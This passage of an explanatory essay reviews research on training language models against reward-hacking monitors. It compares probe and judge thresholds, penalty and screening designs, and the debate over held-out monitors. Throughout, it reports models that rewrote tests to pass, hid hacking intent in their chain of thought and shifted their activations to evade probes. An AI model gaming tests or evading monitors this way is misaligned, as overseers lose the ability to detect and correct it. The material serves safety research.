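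Their results support this advice. Lower thresholds suppressed hacking more effectively, and at the highest threshold the penalties made no difference. The policy did not have to evade the monitor there, because hacking yielded about twice as much reward as trying, even with the occasional penalty. In the table, the advantage of hacking shrinks from 1.58 to 0.50 at the lowest threshold but does not disappear. Doubling the penalty would reverse it at both of the lower thresholds.

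One run shows a danger in the same advice. With the probe at its most sensitive setting, no hacking appeared during training, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60% of answers at first and almost none by the end, partly because the model's activations gradually shifted. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on hacks from other runs, its TPR had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer who read only the model's answers would have counted this run as a complete success. It is a single run, but it suggests checking for shifts in the activations during training, even when the outputs look fine.

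### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

A developer also has to decide how a flag affects training. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that scores above the threshold. A graded penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the score, so it lowers the reward of nearly every answer. Screening excludes flagged answers from training.

GRPO reinforces answers that beat their group's average, so a small group shows how the designs differ. Suppose that four of 16 answers are honest solutions, eight are failed honest attempts and four are hacks, and that the monitor catches three of the hacks without any false alarms. The table gives each answer's reward minus the group's average. (GRPO then rescales these numbers, which doesn't change their signs.)

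| Answer | No monitor | Thresholded penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +1.50 | +2.06 | +1.85 |
| Failed attempt | −1.50 | −0.94 | −1.15 |
| Hack, caught | +1.50 | −0.94 | 0 |
| Hack, missed | +1.50 | +2.06 | +1.85 |

Under either design, a missed hack is reinforced as strongly as an honest solution. The penalty also pushes the policy away from the hacks the monitor caught, which suppresses hacking but sharpens the contrast between detected and undetected hacks. Screening does not push the policy away from caught hacks, so the policy learns less about the monitor.

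The experiments are consistent with this. When Wong and colleagues screened with the probe, the activations didn't shift at all, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge didn't help.

Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues dropped every true hack from training, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests, passed the replacements and did not contain a correct solution. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward. The policy therefore learned to replace the tests, and it was never penalized for doing so when its solution was wrong. A lower threshold helps because it also removes many of these borderline answers, so Wong and colleagues combine screening with a high false-positive rate.

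The graded penalty had the opposite problem. At double weight, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning the policy stopped solving problems and wrote useless answers that the monitor scored low. The penalties were almost as large as the reward for correct code, so the policy could easily raise its total reward by writing wrong answers that looked harmless.

Wong and colleagues measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward across these settings, using the first 20 steps, before hacking began. Runs with a relatively larger penalty had less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) and, when the monitor was a probe, somewhat more shifting of activations (a correlation of magnitude 0.24). A developer who raises the penalty until the hacking stops may therefore also be teaching the model to evade the monitor, though the correlation with activation shifts is much weaker than the one with hacking.

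### Better designs, and a probe that was too weak

Developers can also reduce the incentive to hack by training on easier problems. Under the condition above, the monitor needs a gap of 80 points for a model that solves 20% of problems honestly, but only 51 points for one that solves 49%. When Wong and colleagues trained on a set with the higher solve rate, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and hacking started about 70 steps later. Training for twice as long hardly changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

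They then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks, using lower thresholds, easier problems, a stronger judge and, for the probe, screening instead of penalties. The table gives the change in hacking rate compared with unmonitored training.

| Task | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
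| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

Both improved monitors for medical questions reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did so even though it flagged nearly half of the harmless answers. Lowering its threshold had raised its TPR from 18% to 75% and its FPR from 10% to 48%. The model's medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The task may have been forgiving, because agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned only half the reward of a correct answer.

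Lowering the biography probe's threshold helped little. Its ROC curve was so poor that its TPR for hallucinated biographies in a labelled set rose only from 62% to 68%. At the lower threshold, it caught only about 30% of the hallucinated biographies that appeared as hacking became established in training. With this probe, Wikipedia supported 11% of the claims in the finished model's biographies, the same as with no monitor. The figure was 32% with the improved judge and 49% without the loophole.

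Wong and colleagues chose the lower thresholds for both probes using examples of the hack they wanted to stop. A developer who doesn't yet know the hack would have no such examples, so the researchers suggest instead setting the threshold by the share of answers flagged in the first 15 to 20 steps, when almost every flag is still a false alarm.

They also say that no method fully removed hacking without harming performance, and that monitoring can't replace careful task design. Their evidence comes from one small model and three loopholes they understood in advance. A larger model might find hacks that are harder to label, or evade monitors in more sophisticated ways.

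### Penalties on reasoning and on activations

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor much more to read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can't carry out a long series of dependent steps without writing some of them down. Training also usually rewards only the final answer, which puts little pressure on the reasoning to look good, so when a model is about to cheat, the plan often appears plainly in its chain of thought.

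Penalizing a model for what its reasoning reveals gives it an incentive to hide its intentions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks while a monitor checked its chain of thought for reward hacking. According to the forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), the model kept hacking but stopped making it obvious in its reasoning. The post also reports an objection from a commenter, Josh Levy, that the model could escape the penalty just by hiding its intention, because the monitor had access to its reasoning but not its actions. A monitor with access to both, he argued, might have made honest work the easier option. Baker and colleagues had deliberately separated the two to study the effect of pressure on the reasoning alone.

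Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't fully solve the problem. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and others in which penalties based only on a model's output also made its reasoning less informative. The same weights produce the output and the reasoning, so penalizing one can affect the other.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied probes instead. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, their models learned to cheat on coding tests while deception probes trained on other data monitored the activations. Some models learned to shift their activations, and others learned to justify the cheating in their answers. A large enough penalty for detection, combined with a strong KL penalty, produced honest policies.

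The two probe studies differ on how easily activations shift. Wong and colleagues contrast their result with Taufeeque and colleagues' and conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to shift activations, even though training never differentiates through the probe. The KL penalty may explain some of the difference. Wong and colleagues set its weight to 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default, which left the activations much freer to change. This explanation remains a guess because they did not test stronger values.

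### Keeping monitors out of training, or keeping one back

These results bear on a long-running dispute about whether developers should train against monitors at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against it in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." On this view, a monitor is most valuable as a test at the end of training, and a developer who puts it in the reward loses that test and may get a policy that only looks better.

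*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of the training methods a developer might try produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights can turn a fail into a pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, training makes that change to misaligned models, and a model that passes is probably still only 10% likely to be aligned. If the developer instead runs the test once, after training, and discards any model that fails, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass out of 100 attempts, so a model that passes is 50% likely to be aligned.

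The second approach is expensive because only 18% of attempts pass, so the developer would need between five and six complete training runs on average. It also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. A commenter on the post doubts this, since alignment may be easy enough for most methods to work or hard enough for none to. A developer who studies each failure before the next attempt also brings back some of the pressure. Korbak and colleagues warn that using a monitor to find and fix loopholes can put a kind of evolutionary pressure on reasoning across successive training runs.

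Nanda, a co-author of the reward-hacking study, defends research into training on model activations in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations. Training tends to produce whichever behaviour is easiest to learn, so if the task has an honest solution, a monitor only has to make evasion harder to learn than honesty. This fits the finding that easier problems led to less hacking. Nanda argues that researchers should find out when the method works, without claiming that it is ready for the most advanced models.

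Nanda thinks much depends on whether the developer keeps retraining the probe. If the probe stays fixed, the developer can probably train a fresh one on the finished model and use it as a check. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, each version applies training pressure wherever the information has moved, and the model may end up with activations that no probe can read. A commenter, Bronson Schoen, replied that this argument depends on having a held-out detector that training has not compromised. He predicted that companies would use a profitable technique without checking that they had such a detector.

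Whether a held-out monitor still works after training also depends on correlated errors, in this case between monitors. When Wong and colleagues trained against a probe on layer 22 of the model, activations also shifted at layer 18, but probes on the other three layers they checked showed no similar effect. A held-out probe elsewhere in the model might therefore have kept working. The judges were less independent. Training against Qwen3 235B reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%, and it reduced the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%. A developer who held back one of those three as the final check would have lost most of its value.

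A second monitor is therefore a better check if it is of a different kind from the first. An Anthropic experiment described in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that combining different kinds can also help in training. The researchers trained a model to plant hidden flaws in code. When they monitored only its output or only its reasoning, the model learned to use its reasoning to evade the monitor. When they monitored both, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed undetected.

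I think the case for keeping monitors out of training is strongest for written reasoning. Penalising a model for mentioning a hack leaves the reward for hacking in place, whereas fixing the loophole removes it. Reasoning is also the evidence that developers most need to keep. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, describe monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, and expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The case is weaker for a fixed probe that only screens answers, because that design did not change the activations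 in Wong and colleagues' tests.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect readable reasoning but advise against an absolute rule, because they think some training on the reasoning might improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a way to train on the reasoning without a monitor. They reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer, so the policy has no detector to evade. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.
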